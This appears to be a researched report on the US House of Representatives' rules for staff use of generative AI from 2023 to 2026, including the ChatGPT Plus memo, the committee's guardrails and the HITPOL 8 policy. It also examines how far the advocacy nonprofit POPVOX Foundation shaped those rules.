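# POPVOX Foundation and the House of Representatives' rules for its own use of AI, 2023–2026

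## Who sets the House's technology rules, and what POPVOX Foundation is

The US House of Representatives began setting rules for its own use of generative AI in 2023, and since August 2024 a House-wide policy has governed how members and their staff may use it. Throughout this period POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit staffed mostly by people who once worked in Congress, has explained the rules to House offices and pressed the committees in charge to change them. It is fairly easy to check how much of that advice the House took, but much harder to establish whether it would have done the same without the advice.

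### Who decides what software staff may use

Whether a House staffer can use a chatbot at work depends on decisions at three levels. The Committee on House Administration, a standing committee of representatives, is the top level and must approve the House's technology policies. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, its chairman from 2023, said that overseeing the chamber's day-to-day operations was one of its primary duties, according to the committee's *ICYMI House Administration Holds Member Day Hearing*.

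The Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), whom the House elects, drafts the rules. The CAO's organization provides and runs the chamber's technology, checks products for security and administers the rules for buying them. The committee supervises this work. House Rule II requires the CAO to report to the committee twice a year on finances, current operations and new policies, according to the CAO's *Semiannual Report* (2024).

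Each member office hires its own staff and sets its own practices, so much of what an outsider might call House AI policy is up to a few hundred chiefs of staff. Aubrey Wilson (2025), the foundation's main voice on AI in Congress, told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that the chamber has 441 lawmakers, including six nonvoting members, each free to serve their district in their own way. An office can be stricter than the House but not looser, so a chief of staff may forbid a chatbot that the CAO has approved but may not adopt one that the CAO has not approved. Wilson told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that some members had banned AI in their offices completely while the staff of others had fully adopted it. She added that the House and Senate technology offices avoid telling members exactly how to use approved tools because they want each member to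 decide what they are comfortable with.

House information technology policies are numbered documents in which the CAO, with the committee's approval, sets out what people may do on House systems. They bind member offices, committees, House officers and their employees, along with contractors who use those systems. The AI policy of August 2024 is House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8). These policies are not statutes and impose no duties on AI companies or the public. They also do not apply to the Senate, which has its own technology office and list of approved tools.

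### The modernization subcommittee

Since 2023 the Committee on House Administration has had a subcommittee for improving how the House works. It grew out of the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a temporary body that the House created in January 2019 with six Republicans and six Democrats. Over four years the Select Committee passed 202 recommendations, ranging from better technology to civility training for lawmakers. One was to create a permanent subcommittee to continue its work, and the Committee on House Administration wrote one into its rules at the start of the next Congress.

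The new subcommittee kept some of the Select Committee's practices. It had two Republicans and two Democrats, who sat mixed together at a round table with their witnesses. Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired it, and Derek Kilmer, the Washington Democrat who had led the Select Committee, was its senior Democrat. Unlike the Select Committee, the subcommittee could write legislation, and two of its bills passed the House in its first term.

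The Committee on House Administration's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) counts 113 of the 202 recommendations as closed by December 2024, but the House had fully implemented only 67 of them, about a third of the original list. It had partly implemented 20, another 16 were still in progress with other House offices, and the committee described the last 10 as resolved.

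That list hardly covered AI chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when the Select Committee was finishing its work, so the subcommittee took up the technology as a new topic under its general mandate for "modernization". In 2025 its parent committee renamed it the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation.

### The NIST framework

The committee told House bodies to judge the risks of AI using the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST had published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and does not certify products or set a pass mark. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

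Governing, in this sense, means deciding who is responsible for AI, what policies apply, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. The House does this when the committee approves a policy, and a chief of staff does it on a smaller scale by writing one for a single office. Mapping means identifying what a tool is for, what data it will handle and whom it could harm, before judging it. It should show, for example, that a caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarize a veteran's letter about benefits gives it a lot of private information, while a press aide who asks the same chatbot for a plain-language version of a published bill gives it none.

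Measuring means testing and assessing the identified risks, with numbers where possible. In the House, for example, House Information Resources, the CAO's technology office, assesses a product's cybersecurity before staff may use it. Managing means acting on the results, whether by accepting a risk, reducing it, monitoring it or dropping the tool. An early example of reducing a risk is the CAO's 2023 memo on ChatGPT Plus, which kept sensitive data out of the chatbot.

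The framework lists topics to consider but doesn't prescribe a decision, so two House offices could work carefully through all four functions and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. Because it is a public government document that almost any adviser might have recommended in 2023, the committee's choice of it is poor evidence of any one group's influence.

### POPVOX Foundation

POPVOX Foundation has its origins in POPVOX, a company that Marci Harris co-founded in 2010. Harris, a lawyer, had worked for Democrats on the House Ways and Means Committee during the drafting of the Affordable Care Act, when constituent email surged. She recalls in Roll Call's *Does your Congress need fixing?* (2024) that she kept a list of things she wanted to fix and found that nobody inside Congress had the job of taking such ideas. The POPVOX website gave constituents and lawmakers a public record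 of who supported what, and why. Harris still represented the company when she testified before the Select Committee in 2019 (*Improving Constituent Engagement through Technology*).

The nonprofit followed in 2021. According to the company's account in POPVOX, its team had concluded that legislatures' lack of capacity to handle the input they received was a bigger problem than public engagement. The foundation does research, trains staff and builds prototype tools for Congress and for parliaments abroad.

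Most of its people have worked in Congress. Danielle Stewart, an adviser, became communications director in 2019 to Tom Graves, then the Select Committee's vice chair, according to a biography in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Anne Meeker, a former managing director of the foundation, had earlier directed casework in a congressional office.

POPVOX Foundation's work centers on the "pacing problem", a phrase from Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University. Apolitical's *Here’s what happens when tech outpaces government* quotes him and his co-editors on a "growing gap" between the pace of science and technology and the slower response of legal and ethical oversight. The foundation divides the problem into three parts: lawmakers may not understand a technology well enough to make policy on it, the executive branch may modernize faster than the legislature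 that is supposed to oversee it, and the legislature may keep working with outdated tools. House rules on staff use of AI fall mainly under the third.

If the gap is the danger, then every month a tool waits for approval does harm. In keeping with that idea, the foundation's advice has leaned toward faster approval and more training. An office responsible for cybersecurity could consider that month well spent. Wilson's 2025 testimony called rigorous security review critical to the House, but argued that a year-long review makes little sense in a chamber with two-year terms.

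In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson told House appropriators in March 2026 that the foundation's "philanthropically funded, vendor-neutral position" made it a trusted resource for congressional staff. The available figures are consistent with the claim of philanthropic funding. The Hewlett Foundation's *POPVOX Foundation* (2021) lists a two-year grant of $300,000, and pages with the same title from 2022 and 2023 list a further $300,000 and $100,000. Democracy Fund, another grantmaker, also lists the foundation on a page titled *POPVOX Foundation*. For 2024, GrantWatch's *POPVOX Foundation*, a summary of the tax filing, gives revenue of $1,388,803, all but $28 of it from grants and gifts. That category can include gifts from companies, so the total alone doesn't show whether any of the money came from technology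 firms.

"Vendor-neutral" needs a larger qualification, because the foundation shares its head with POPVOX, Inc., a company that has relaunched to build AI tools for legislatures. POPVOX describes the two as separate organizations with one mission, and it names Harris as chief executive of the company and executive director of the foundation. Staff have also moved between them. POPVOX, Inc. announced that Meeker, who had joined the company in 2020 and helped start the foundation a year later, was coming back to work on AI products for state and local government. Wilson did not recommend in 2025 or 2026 testimony that the House buy anything from the company, but the company could well gain if legislatures approved such tools more quickly.

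### From the committee to the foundation

Wilson's career bears most directly on the question of influence because she worked for the Committee on House Administration. She started on Capitol Hill as a junior aide to Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican who later sat on that committee. In January 2020 she joined the committee as a congressional fellow to track how the legislative branch carried out the Select Committee's first recommendations, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Aubrey Wilson Biography*. In the 2021–2022 Congress she was director of oversight and modernization for the committee's Republicans, then in the minority under Rodney Davis. Roll Call describes her as a key point of contact between those Republicans and the Select Committee.

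When Republicans took the majority in 2023, Aubrey Wilson became deputy staff director under Steil. LegiStorm's *House Administration Committee*, which republishes House payroll records, shows her starting in that post on February 1, 2023, and still holding it on March 31. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aubrey Wilson Biography* (2026) credits her with overseeing the modernization subcommittee's inaugural session. The subcommittee held its first hearing on March 9, and the witness was Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO.

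Wilson joined the foundation later in 2023. Her testimony doesn't give the month, and the payroll entry shows only that she was still with the committee at the end of March. It is unclear whether she still worked for the committee in June, when the CAO sent the ChatGPT Plus memo. By January 2024 she was the foundation's director of government innovation and had written a report with Harris on how legislatures were adopting AI. By June 2026 she was its managing director.

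Wilson's move makes it harder to tell why the committee and the foundation agreed. She knew the committee's staff, plans and unfinished business, and had helped set up the subcommittee that the foundation went on to advise. Where the two later wanted the same thing, the foundation may have persuaded the committee, but it is just as possible that Wilson brought with her a view already common among the committee's staff and kept arguing for it from outside.

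### How an outside group can reach the House

The House does not have to publish a draft of its AI rules, invite public comments or answer the important ones. Executive agencies usually must do so when they issue regulations, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, but the Act's definition of an agency leaves out Congress, and the Constitution lets each chamber determine the rules of its own proceedings. Even an executive agency could probably skip the comment process for a policy on staff use of AI, because the Act exempts matters of agency management and personnel. Influence on the House's rules is therefore harder to trace, since there is no file of public comments to compare with the final text and the House has no duty to explain why it accepted one suggestion and refused another.

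The committee has moved quickly through the public part of revising other internal rules. *Markup of Committee Resolution 118-22* (Committee on House Administration, 2024) is the transcript of a meeting on September 28, 2023, at which the committee revised three handbooks of regulations, including the one for member offices. The texts had been public for at least 24 hours. The members adopted all three together, without objection, and dealt with several other measures in a meeting that ran from 10:03 to 10:20 a.m. The senior Democrat, Joseph Morelle, thanked two people by name for their work on the changes. An outside group that wanted to influence the handbooks would have needed to reach people like them weeks earlier.

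Testifying at a hearing is the most visible way for outsiders to contribute, and it normally requires an invitation. The modernization subcommittee invited Wilson in December 2025. It had held only four hearings before the House's AI policy took effect in August 2024. Its own list of witnesses for those hearings includes nobody from POPVOX Foundation, so the foundation did not make any contribution to that policy as a witness there.

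Outside groups can also send written testimony to the appropriations subcommittee that funds the legislative branch. One example, *Testimony Related to the Establishment and Scope of the House Office of Talent Management* (Wilson and Swift, 2024), addressed a proposed talent office, a data management plan for Congress and an agreement between the chambers to develop technology together. The Appropriations Committee must consent to any spending from the Modernization Initiatives Account, a separate budget line for modernization that received $2 million a year in fiscal 2021 and 2022 and $10 million a year from 2023 to 2025.

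POPVOX Foundation doesn't need permission to publish advice for congressional staff. In *Fall in Love with AI*, it and the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, offered staff sample prompts for getting started with chatbots. POPVOX Foundation also published *First Branch Forecast*, a newsletter on the workings of Congress, from October 2023 until early 2024. The newsletter's team came from the advocacy group Demand Progress, whose *Announcing a New Home for First Branch Forecast* mentions earlier joint work with POPVOX Foundation to help members and staff learn about AI.

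Training may be the foundation's most direct channel of influence, because it can affect decisions that the committee leaves to each office. Wilson told Tews that chiefs of staff invite her in to meet with the whole team. She begins with the tools and limits that the House has approved, then turns to the office's own policy. If the office has none, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss what it should contain. The foundation can thus help shape an office's rules for its staff without a committee vote.

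Informal contact is the hardest channel to document. The committee's 2024 report says the subcommittee routinely sought ideas from experts in civil society, business and universities, but it does not trace particular ideas to particular conversations. Some of the meetings were closed, including two roundtables in 2024 on how companies do business with the House. If Wilson or a former colleague made a suggestion to the other by phone, it would leave no public record.

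## 2023: permission to test ChatGPT, and the foundation's first guidance

Some House members used ChatGPT openly before the chamber had any rules for it. According to the Committee on House Administration (2024), in January 2023 Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read an AI-generated speech on the House floor, and Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. In February, *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) discussed the risks and benefits of such tools for the legislative branch, including the chance to free staff from routine office work. Marci Harris repeated that point a year later as a co-author of the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024).

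### The AI Advisory Group

On April 6, 2023, the CAO announced a working group for staff who wanted to try ChatGPT, with 40 licenses for the paid version, ChatGPT Plus. The House Digital Service, the CAO's in-house digital team, ran the group, which became known as the AI Advisory Group. Offices got free licenses and in return sent regular reports on what had worked and what had failed. The team removed names from the reports and posted summaries for all House staff.

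The group soon outgrew its 40 licenses. John Clocker, the deputy CAO, told the committee in January 2024 that the first phase had included over 200 staffers from about 150 member, committee and leadership offices (Clocker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). A month earlier, the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) had also reported over 200 staffers, but from "over 120 Offices". The committee may have been using an older count.

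Participants found ChatGPT useful for proofreading, summarizing reports, formatting data and drafting memos, letters and press releases. It did badly at answering questions about the text of legislation, compiling court cases and sounding like the member. Clocker called the feedback very positive and quoted three anonymous users, one of whom said the tool had cut response times on "all of our correspondence with constituents". This is thin evidence that the tool saved time, because the participants had volunteered, the CAO picked the quotations, and Clocker gave no measurements.

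The often-repeated figure of 200 use cases may include ideas nobody had tried. In October 2023 the committee credited the CAO with a list of "over 200 possible use cases". By December 2024 the committee had dropped the word "possible" and wrote that the House had "collected over 200 use cases".

POPVOX Foundation briefed Congress that April. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era* (Harris and Wilson, 2024) lists what the foundation recommended. Within about three months, Congress should let staff experiment, clarify the rules on tools and encourage offices to share what they learned. Within three to six months, it should hold hearings, encourage the vendors of constituent-mail software to add AI, and commission studies from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

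The House did much of this, but Harris and Wilson wrote that it "independently took an approach that hewed closely to these suggestions", so the foundation did not claim to have caused it. Their recommendation on sharing information uses the House's AI working group as its example, which suggests the trial was already planned or running when the foundation gave its advice.

### The June memo

Catherine Szpindor, the CAO, set House-wide rules in a memo to all staff, *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (2023). The memo is dated Friday, June 23, but Axios' *Scoop* (2023), the first press report, puts its release on Monday, June 26. The Committee on House Administration had provisionally authorized ChatGPT Plus, subject to several conditions.

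Szpindor allowed staff to use only ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, because it had privacy features she considered necessary to protect House data. She ruled out all other large language models, the kind of AI system behind such chatbots. According to Clocker, the CAO's lawyers and cybersecurity staff had also reviewed Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The CAO approved ChatGPT Plus after securing changes to its terms and conditions.

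Offices could use ChatGPT for "research and evaluation only". They could experiment to see how it might help their work, but could not "incorporate it into regular workflow". An office could therefore test ChatGPT on a task but not use it routinely for that same task. Szpindor did not explain how much testing would count as regular use. The staffer who reported faster replies on all constituent correspondence seems to have broken the rule, unless the comment dates from before the memo.

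Staff could enter only non-sensitive data into the chatbot. Szpindor told them, for example, not to paste in "any blocks of text that have not already been made public". Taken literally, that excludes most of what a member office handles, including constituents' letters, draft speeches and notes for the member, even when the contents are harmless.

Staff also had to turn on ChatGPT's privacy settings, which were off by default. These stopped the service from keeping a history of conversations and from feeding them back into the model. According to the Brennan Center essay, the settings also disabled plug-ins that could read PDFs and the option to build custom versions of ChatGPT.

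Lieu objected within days. In FedScoop's *Congressional AI proponent Ted Lieu pushes back on ChatGPT restrictions*, he argued that if the CAO had decided ChatGPT was not a security threat, each member should decide how their office used it. He said his own staff could look things up on Bard if they wanted, although the memo had just ruled Bard out. His argument works better against the workflow limit than against the limits on data and products. A member can reasonably decide how their office drafts letters, but Clocker warned that offices using unvetted tools "may compromise the House network", which all offices share.

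The CAO's office told FedScoop that the memo was not legally enforceable and was meant as best-practice guidance. Many staff probably didn't realize this, because the memo repeatedly used the phrase "not authorized". Harris and Wilson also called the House and Senate guidance "unenforceable", but for the practical reason that staff were already using chatbots in unapproved ways and would do so more as they came to rely on them elsewhere. They wanted Congress to respond by giving staff more secure and private access to AI, beyond commercial subscriptions.

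### The request for a policy and the flash reports

The Committee on House Administration wanted something fuller than a memo. In June 2023 it brought in a nonpartisan specialist on loan from the GAO to work on AI policy for House operations, and in August it asked the CAO for an AI policy. In September the CAO's cybersecurity office began assessing House AI governance against the NIST AI framework. A preliminary draft of the policy arrived in March 2024, and in a later report the committee pointedly gave that date alongside the date of its request.

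In September the committee began publishing monthly flash reports on AI in the legislative branch. The first, on September 14, announced that the committee had asked several support bodies for monthly updates on their lists of AI use cases and efforts to publish them, their governance documents, and any pilots, advisory groups or staff training. It also suggested pilots, such as a system that would let people question historical congressional figures, and proposed a fast track for new AI features in software that the House already used.

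Harris and Wilson welcomed the report a few days later in FedScoop's *House ‘flash report’ on AI signals capacity gains*. They praised the committee for helping AI adoption proceed at a "safe, but active pace" and for building on the NIST framework. A note at the end disclosed that Wilson had recently worked for the committee, so she had changed employers by mid-September at the latest and was praising her former colleagues' initiative.

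The flash reports show the committee pressing the CAO to be more open, with limited success. In October the committee noted that the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the Clerk of the House had published lists of their AI uses. The CAO had its 200-odd possible uses but no public list, and on November 14 the committee "strongly" encouraged it to publish one. The committee also told the CAO to review the House's approved vendors and related data rules before spending time on other AI tools or pilots.

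On December 18 the committee announced that the CAO would keep a comprehensive list for House staff only, while the committee released selected items to the public. It said the internal list would increase "transparency, knowledge sharing, and accountability", the same phrase it had used a month earlier to justify a public list. The public received a table of nine uses, which the committee described as non-exhaustive. Clocker testified in January that the committee had published the CAO's inventory online. If he meant this table, what the committee had published was much shorter than the full list.

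The report listed "AI-generated constituent correspondence" among the nine things for which the House was "currently using AI". ChatGPT was still banned from regular workflows, though the report noted that the CAO was discussing whether to relax the ban. The letters may therefore have come from tests, or from other approved software with AI features. The committee expected that staff might be able to use ChatGPT Plus in normal work "as soon as 2024", with caveats, and invited them to request other AI tools.

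### What POPVOX Foundation told offices

The foundation's guidance was for staff who had to apply these rules. It published an explainer on the House and Senate rules, which its later guides link to when they mention approved tools. It also offered a model policy that member offices could adapt. (The 2025 edition, *Generative AI Use Policy*, has sections on prohibited uses, compliance and training.) On November 20 the foundation held introductory webinars with the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's invitation, *A Legislative Staffer's Beginner's Guide to AI*, advertised an overview of the House-approved tools and practices for offices to adopt.

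In December, the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation published *Unleashing Efficiency*, a short guide for chiefs of staff and office managers. The two groups wrote that uncertainty about the rules was holding back adoption. They also cited internal scans of network traffic suggesting that up to a quarter of House staff already used generative AI regularly. If that is right, regular users far outnumbered the 200 or so people in the advisory group.

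About half of the guide's advice came directly from the House. Its section on risks reproduced word for word the House Digital Service's internal guidance on accuracy, bias, cybersecurity, ethics, the tools' limitations and data protection. The guide told offices to check every factual claim, edit drafts heavily to keep the member's voice, never give an AI tool internal or sensitive documents such as draft bills, and consult the House and Senate policies when in doubt.

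The two groups added the rest themselves. They advised each office to write a policy, which the June memo had not asked for. They also urged members and offices to experiment "through trial and error", provided that the office was transparent about its use of AI and its leadership could monitor that use and adjust the internal policy to match what the member wanted. They did not specify whether transparency meant telling the chief of staff, the constituent or the public.

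The CAO soon supported office policies too, though it may already have been considering them. In his January testimony, Clocker recommended that offices adopt them and suggested that the CAO and the committee could write a model for offices to customize. The foundation had already published one, but Clocker didn't mention it and cited the committee's Model Employee Handbook as his precedent.

The two sets of advice differ for a caseworker who wants help answering a letter about a missing tax refund. Under the memo, she could not paste the letter into ChatGPT Plus, even with the constituent's name deleted, because the letter had not been published. She could paste in a public IRS page and ask for a plain summary, or ask for a template and fill in the personal details herself. She could do this only as an experiment, and could not make it her normal way of answering tax letters even if it saved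 her an hour a day.

An office policy modeled on *Unleashing Efficiency* would also keep the letter out of the chatbot, since its data rule is the same as the House's. The difference would come after the test. The caseworker would tell her chief of staff that she was using ChatGPT, the chief of staff would look at the replies, and if they were good, the office could adjust its policy and keep using the chatbot. That is a sensible way to run a trial, but the memo prohibited continued use. An office that also followed the guide's advice to know what was allowed would have had to stop after the test and wait for the CAO.

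The foundation read the data rule more loosely in its casework guide the following spring, while the House still limited ChatGPT Plus to research and evaluation. In *AI Tools for Casework*, Meeker (2024) told caseworkers to keep identifying information out of chatbots, but her sample prompt consists of notes from a phone call about a constituent's refund, with the constituent identified only as "C". The notes mention suspected identity theft, elective surgery and calls from bill collectors. Nobody had made such notes public, though they are arguably no longer sensitive without a name.

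Meeker demonstrated how to summarize a hearing with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because it might handle long texts better. She warned that neither chamber had approved it and advised staff to consult their office's leadership. The transcript was public, so there was little to leak, but a chief of staff had no authority to approve Claude for House work. *Unleashing Efficiency* had also listed Claude and the image generator Midjourney among its tools, with a reminder that Congress had approved only some of them.

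The foundation was more open about wanting a wider choice of tools when it commented on the Senate. In December 2023 the Senate's technology office authorized ChatGPT, Bard and Microsoft's chatbot, also for research and evaluation, while House staff ended the year with one approved chatbot. The office's *Senate SAA CIO Notice on Conversational AI Services* told staff to keep sensitive information out and to assume others could see whatever they typed. In Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023), Wilson commended the Senate for assessing a range of tools and offering staff "a broad toolkit".

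## 2024: the guardrails, the House AI policy and the foundation's requests

### The January hearing

On January 30, 2024, the Committee on House Administration held a public hearing on how Congress and its support agencies were using AI. All four witnesses worked in the legislative branch. The committee's *Top Takeaways from Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Innovation within the Legislative Branch* lists them as Judith Conklin of the Library of Congress, Hugh Halpern of the Government Publishing Office, Taka Ariga of the GAO and John Clocker, the deputy CAO.

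Clocker told the committee that the CAO's cybersecurity office expected to write a House policy on generative AI. The office had found, in an assessment against the NIST AI framework, that the House needed one, along with guidance and training for users, and had stressed a "conservative approach" to deployment. Clocker also warned that about 160 cloud services the House had approved would need another security review if they added AI features.

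CAO staff had shared some ideas for the policy at a congressional hackathon in September 2023, which gave people outside the CAO's organization an early chance to react. Clocker didn't say who attended or what they suggested.

In Government Executive's *How Congress is gearing up to take advantage of generative AI* (2024), Yuri Beckelman, chief of staff to Maxwell Frost of Florida, said his office was holding off on generative AI until it saw more policies and heard what other offices had learned. Beckelman was not averse to technology, having been staff director of the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. Aubrey Wilson, by then at POPVOX Foundation, said in the same article that the House hearing and a similar Senate one the week before showed "a really amazing evolution". She spoke there about the promise of AI and made no suggestions for the coming policy.

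### The roundtable and the five guardrails

On March 19 the committee held a private roundtable on how much authority the House might delegate to AI in its own operations. It invited four outside experts, listed in its next flash report: Elham Tabassi of NIST, John Turner of the Defense Department, Jennifer Pahlka of the Federation of American Scientists and Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. None of the four was listed as being from POPVOX Foundation. The CAO, the Clerk, the Parliamentarian and other House officials took part, and senior staff from many member offices attended.

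The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, appears to describe the same meeting and puts the audience at about 150 chiefs of staff. If that is right, the committee reached about a third of the chamber's member offices at once. The article also credits the meeting with producing the first AI guidance for Capitol Hill, but the CAO's memo on ChatGPT Plus came nine months earlier.

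The Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), the collected flash reports, calls the roundtable the "first known instance of elected officials directly discussing AI's use in parliamentary operations". That claim is hard to reconcile with the public hearing seven weeks earlier, at which members of the same committee discussed AI in the legislative branch.

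In April the committee published five AI guardrails, which it said drew on the roundtable and many other documents:

- **Human oversight and decision-making.** People must make the final decisions, above all those with a significant impact, and must understand the limits and biases of what an AI tool gives them.
- **Clear and comprehensive policies.** House bodies should have AI policies that cover privacy, data security and ethics, and should keep accurate inventories of the AI they use.
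- **Robust testing and evaluation.** Offices should test a tool for reliability and bias before using it, then keep monitoring it, including the data that goes in and comes out.
- **Transparency and disclosure.** Offices should explain how they use AI, what data it processes and how they protect that data.
- **Education and upskilling.** Members and staff need continuing training in what AI can do, where it fails and which rules apply.

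The committee was most tentative about disclosure in lawmaking, writing only that "there should be considerations for disclosing" AI's part in drafting legislation. It did not specify whether disclosure was required. The committee followed its own advice in the report, where a footnote disclosed that staff had used an AI tool midway through the drafting to make the text clearer and shorter, as FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* noted.

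The guardrails were deliberately general so that offices could apply them to their own practices. A chief of staff could not tell from them whether a caseworker was allowed to paste a constituent's letter into a chatbot. They had more effect on purchasing. Between April and June, the committee added them to the forms it used to approve technology spending and immediately began applying them to funding requests.

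The committee started there because its review of vendors had found that AI was already spreading through the House inside software that staff used every day. A rule about chatbots would miss much of this use, but a check at the point of purchase could catch it.

The committee also contacted House-approved vendors of transcription and casework software to tell them about the guardrails and ask what AI features they planned. This was more cautious than POPVOX Foundation's 2023 recommendation that Congress encourage the makers of constituent-mail software to add AI. The committee said vendors had already been "rushing to deploy" AI throughout 2023.

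The guardrails on human review, written policies and training also resemble the advice the foundation gave offices in December 2023. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the Government Publishing Office, which the committee oversees, had issued a directive with similar rules in October 2023. The directive required a review process for new AI systems, ethical use, compliance with privacy policies, and training on the NIST AI framework for employees who use AI.

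### From the first draft to the announcement

The committee sent the CAO comments on its preliminary March draft, and the CAO revised the draft to fit the guardrails and the NIST AI framework. In May the CAO met with NIST for technical feedback. In May and June it discussed the draft with other House offices and the Senate, and in late June it formally submitted the policy to the committee.

The committee approved the AI policy in late August, and it took effect on August 28 as HITPOL 8. The public announcement came on September 19. The process had taken about a year from the committee's request. The committee reported consulting only government bodies on the draft.

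In February the CAO stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, so offices that wanted to keep it had to buy it themselves. The CAO also stopped requiring offices to report how they used it, which it hoped would increase use. But this meant it no longer received regular evidence from member offices while it was writing rules for them. The second phase of its trial gathered feedback mainly from institutional offices such as the Clerk and the Legislative Counsel, whose uses were more specialized and often more technical.

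The other decision was to postpone widespread AI training until the policy was ready. In April the committee urged the CAO to start immediately instead of waiting for the summer, but in July it reported that the CAO had "chosen to hold off". The CAO had a reasonable case, since training people on rules that were about to change could confuse them. But staff already had access to ChatGPT Plus, and the delay left them to learn from colleagues, the CAO's earlier guidance or outside groups.

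### What is public about HITPOL 8

The House has not released the full text of HITPOL 8. Nextgov/FCW's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* attributed this to the sensitivity of the policy's cybersecurity recommendations. That justifies withholding the security instructions, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold the rest, since a list of forbidden uses would do little to help an attacker. The text was still unpublished in 2026, when FedScoop quoted Wilson's complaint that there was also no public list of approved tools.

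According to the committee's summaries, HITPOL 8 sets principles for responsible use, defines permitted and prohibited use cases, requires everyone who uses AI on House systems to protect House and member data, and makes the inventory of AI use cases a standing requirement. The CAO's inventory remained internal.

The Committee on House Administration said in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) that any House staffer could suggest an idea or a tool. The CAO set up an online form for suggestions. After an initial check, cybersecurity staff review the proposal, and senior staff in the CAO's AI Center of Excellence discuss it. The CAO then makes a recommendation to the committee, which decides. The CAO presented this process as its way of carrying out the map, measure and manage functions of the NIST AI framework, and the policy itself as covering the fourth, govern.

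The House reviews each tool together with its intended use, so it could approve a product for summarizing published bills and refuse the same product for sorting constituents' mail. This fits the risks better than a single verdict on each product, but it requires more reviews because each new use of a familiar tool may raise new questions.

The committee's one example of a use case that the House could fast-track was AI that supplements assistive technology. A neurological disease had weakened the speech of Jennifer Wexton of Virginia, and in July she began using an AI model of her earlier voice. The committee listed her case among the notable events of the Congress but did not say that it had prompted the fast track.

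Its example of a prohibited use was generating deepfake images and using them without the owner's permission. The committee did not explain whether "owner" meant the person in the picture or whoever held the rights to it.

More detail came out in August 2026 from internal policies that the Washington Post had obtained. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, House guidance barred staff from putting constituent information or other sensitive material into a chatbot, generating deepfakes, and using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. The newspaper was describing the guidance in force in 2026, so some of these rules may have been added after the 2024 policy.

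In theory, the penalties range from losing access to AI tools to dismissal, fines and prison. Nobody the reporters asked could name a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined a staffer for breaking the AI rules, and most of the staff they interviewed did not know the rules. The CAO's office would not comment on enforcement.

Neither the September announcement nor the two flash reports that followed say whether HITPOL 8 ended the research-and-evaluation limit on ChatGPT Plus, which was probably the most practical question for many offices. The CAO gave House staff a plain-language explanation of the policy, a page of frequently asked questions and a list of vetted use cases with their current status, but outsiders advising those offices had no official public version of any of these.

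The committee promised to review the policy at least once each session of Congress, or every year. It chose this over a review every two years so the rules could adapt quickly, and by October it was collecting feedback from member offices and committees. As of the July report, however, the AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding and borrowed people from other teams. In the fall, the CAO said that adopting AI successfully would take "significant new investments" in people, governance and technology.

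### What the foundation asked for in 2024

POPVOX Foundation's most direct work on AI that year was teaching staff to use it, while the CAO was holding back its own training. In February, POPVOX Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation published sample prompts built around an imaginary bill, the Try AI in Government Act. The prompts showed staff how to draft a letter seeking cosponsors, a one-page summary, social media posts and a reply to a worried constituent.

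The guide was strict about what staff could enter into the chatbot. It told them never to enter personal or nonpublic information, and to check the output as if an intern had written it. For an unpublished bill, they should enter a list of the bill's effects instead of its text. For a constituent's letter, they should summarize the concerns in their own words instead of pasting in any of the letter. The guide was less strict about what staff could use the chatbot for. It described ChatGPT Plus as "approved for use in the House and Senate" without mentioning the research-and-evaluation limit, and its examples were all ordinary office tasks.

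In her April casework guide, Meeker did state the limit, and she also showed some of the errors that chatbots make. When she asked ChatGPT for an overview of a job-training program for disabled veterans, it used an outdated name for the program. Its draft form letter included a promise to comply with privacy laws, though Meeker noted that Congress is exempt from most of them. Claude summarized a hearing of the Senate's aging committee but attributed it to the House Ways and Means Committee.

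The foundation's formal requests to the House in 2024 were mostly about data and shared technology. In April, Wilson and Swift told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Establishment and Scope of the House Office* that nobody had mapped how legislative data moves through Congress from beginning to end. They wanted the technology chiefs of the House, the Senate and four support agencies to write a common data management plan that included such a map. They gave the arrival of large language models as one reason Congress needed to manage its data better.

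Wilson and Swift also wanted the chambers to agree on how to develop software together. The House Clerk had spent years building the Comparative Print Suite, an AI-based tool that shows how a bill would change existing law, and the Senate had built its own electronic signature system, Quill. Each chamber had to negotiate for access to the other's tool. Wilson and Swift proposed a working group that would form within 30 days of the appropriations subcommittee's report on its funding bill and publish its progress every two months.

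The Committee on House Administration was already interested in data governance. In November 2023 it had agreed with the Clerk that the House needed a more formal framework for governing data, and in February 2024 it added a section on the subject to its guide for House offices. The foundation's plan was more ambitious because it covered the whole legislative branch. By December the committee had not adopted anything so broad. That month it listed how best to manage data and how to encourage agencies to share code among the questions for the next Congress.

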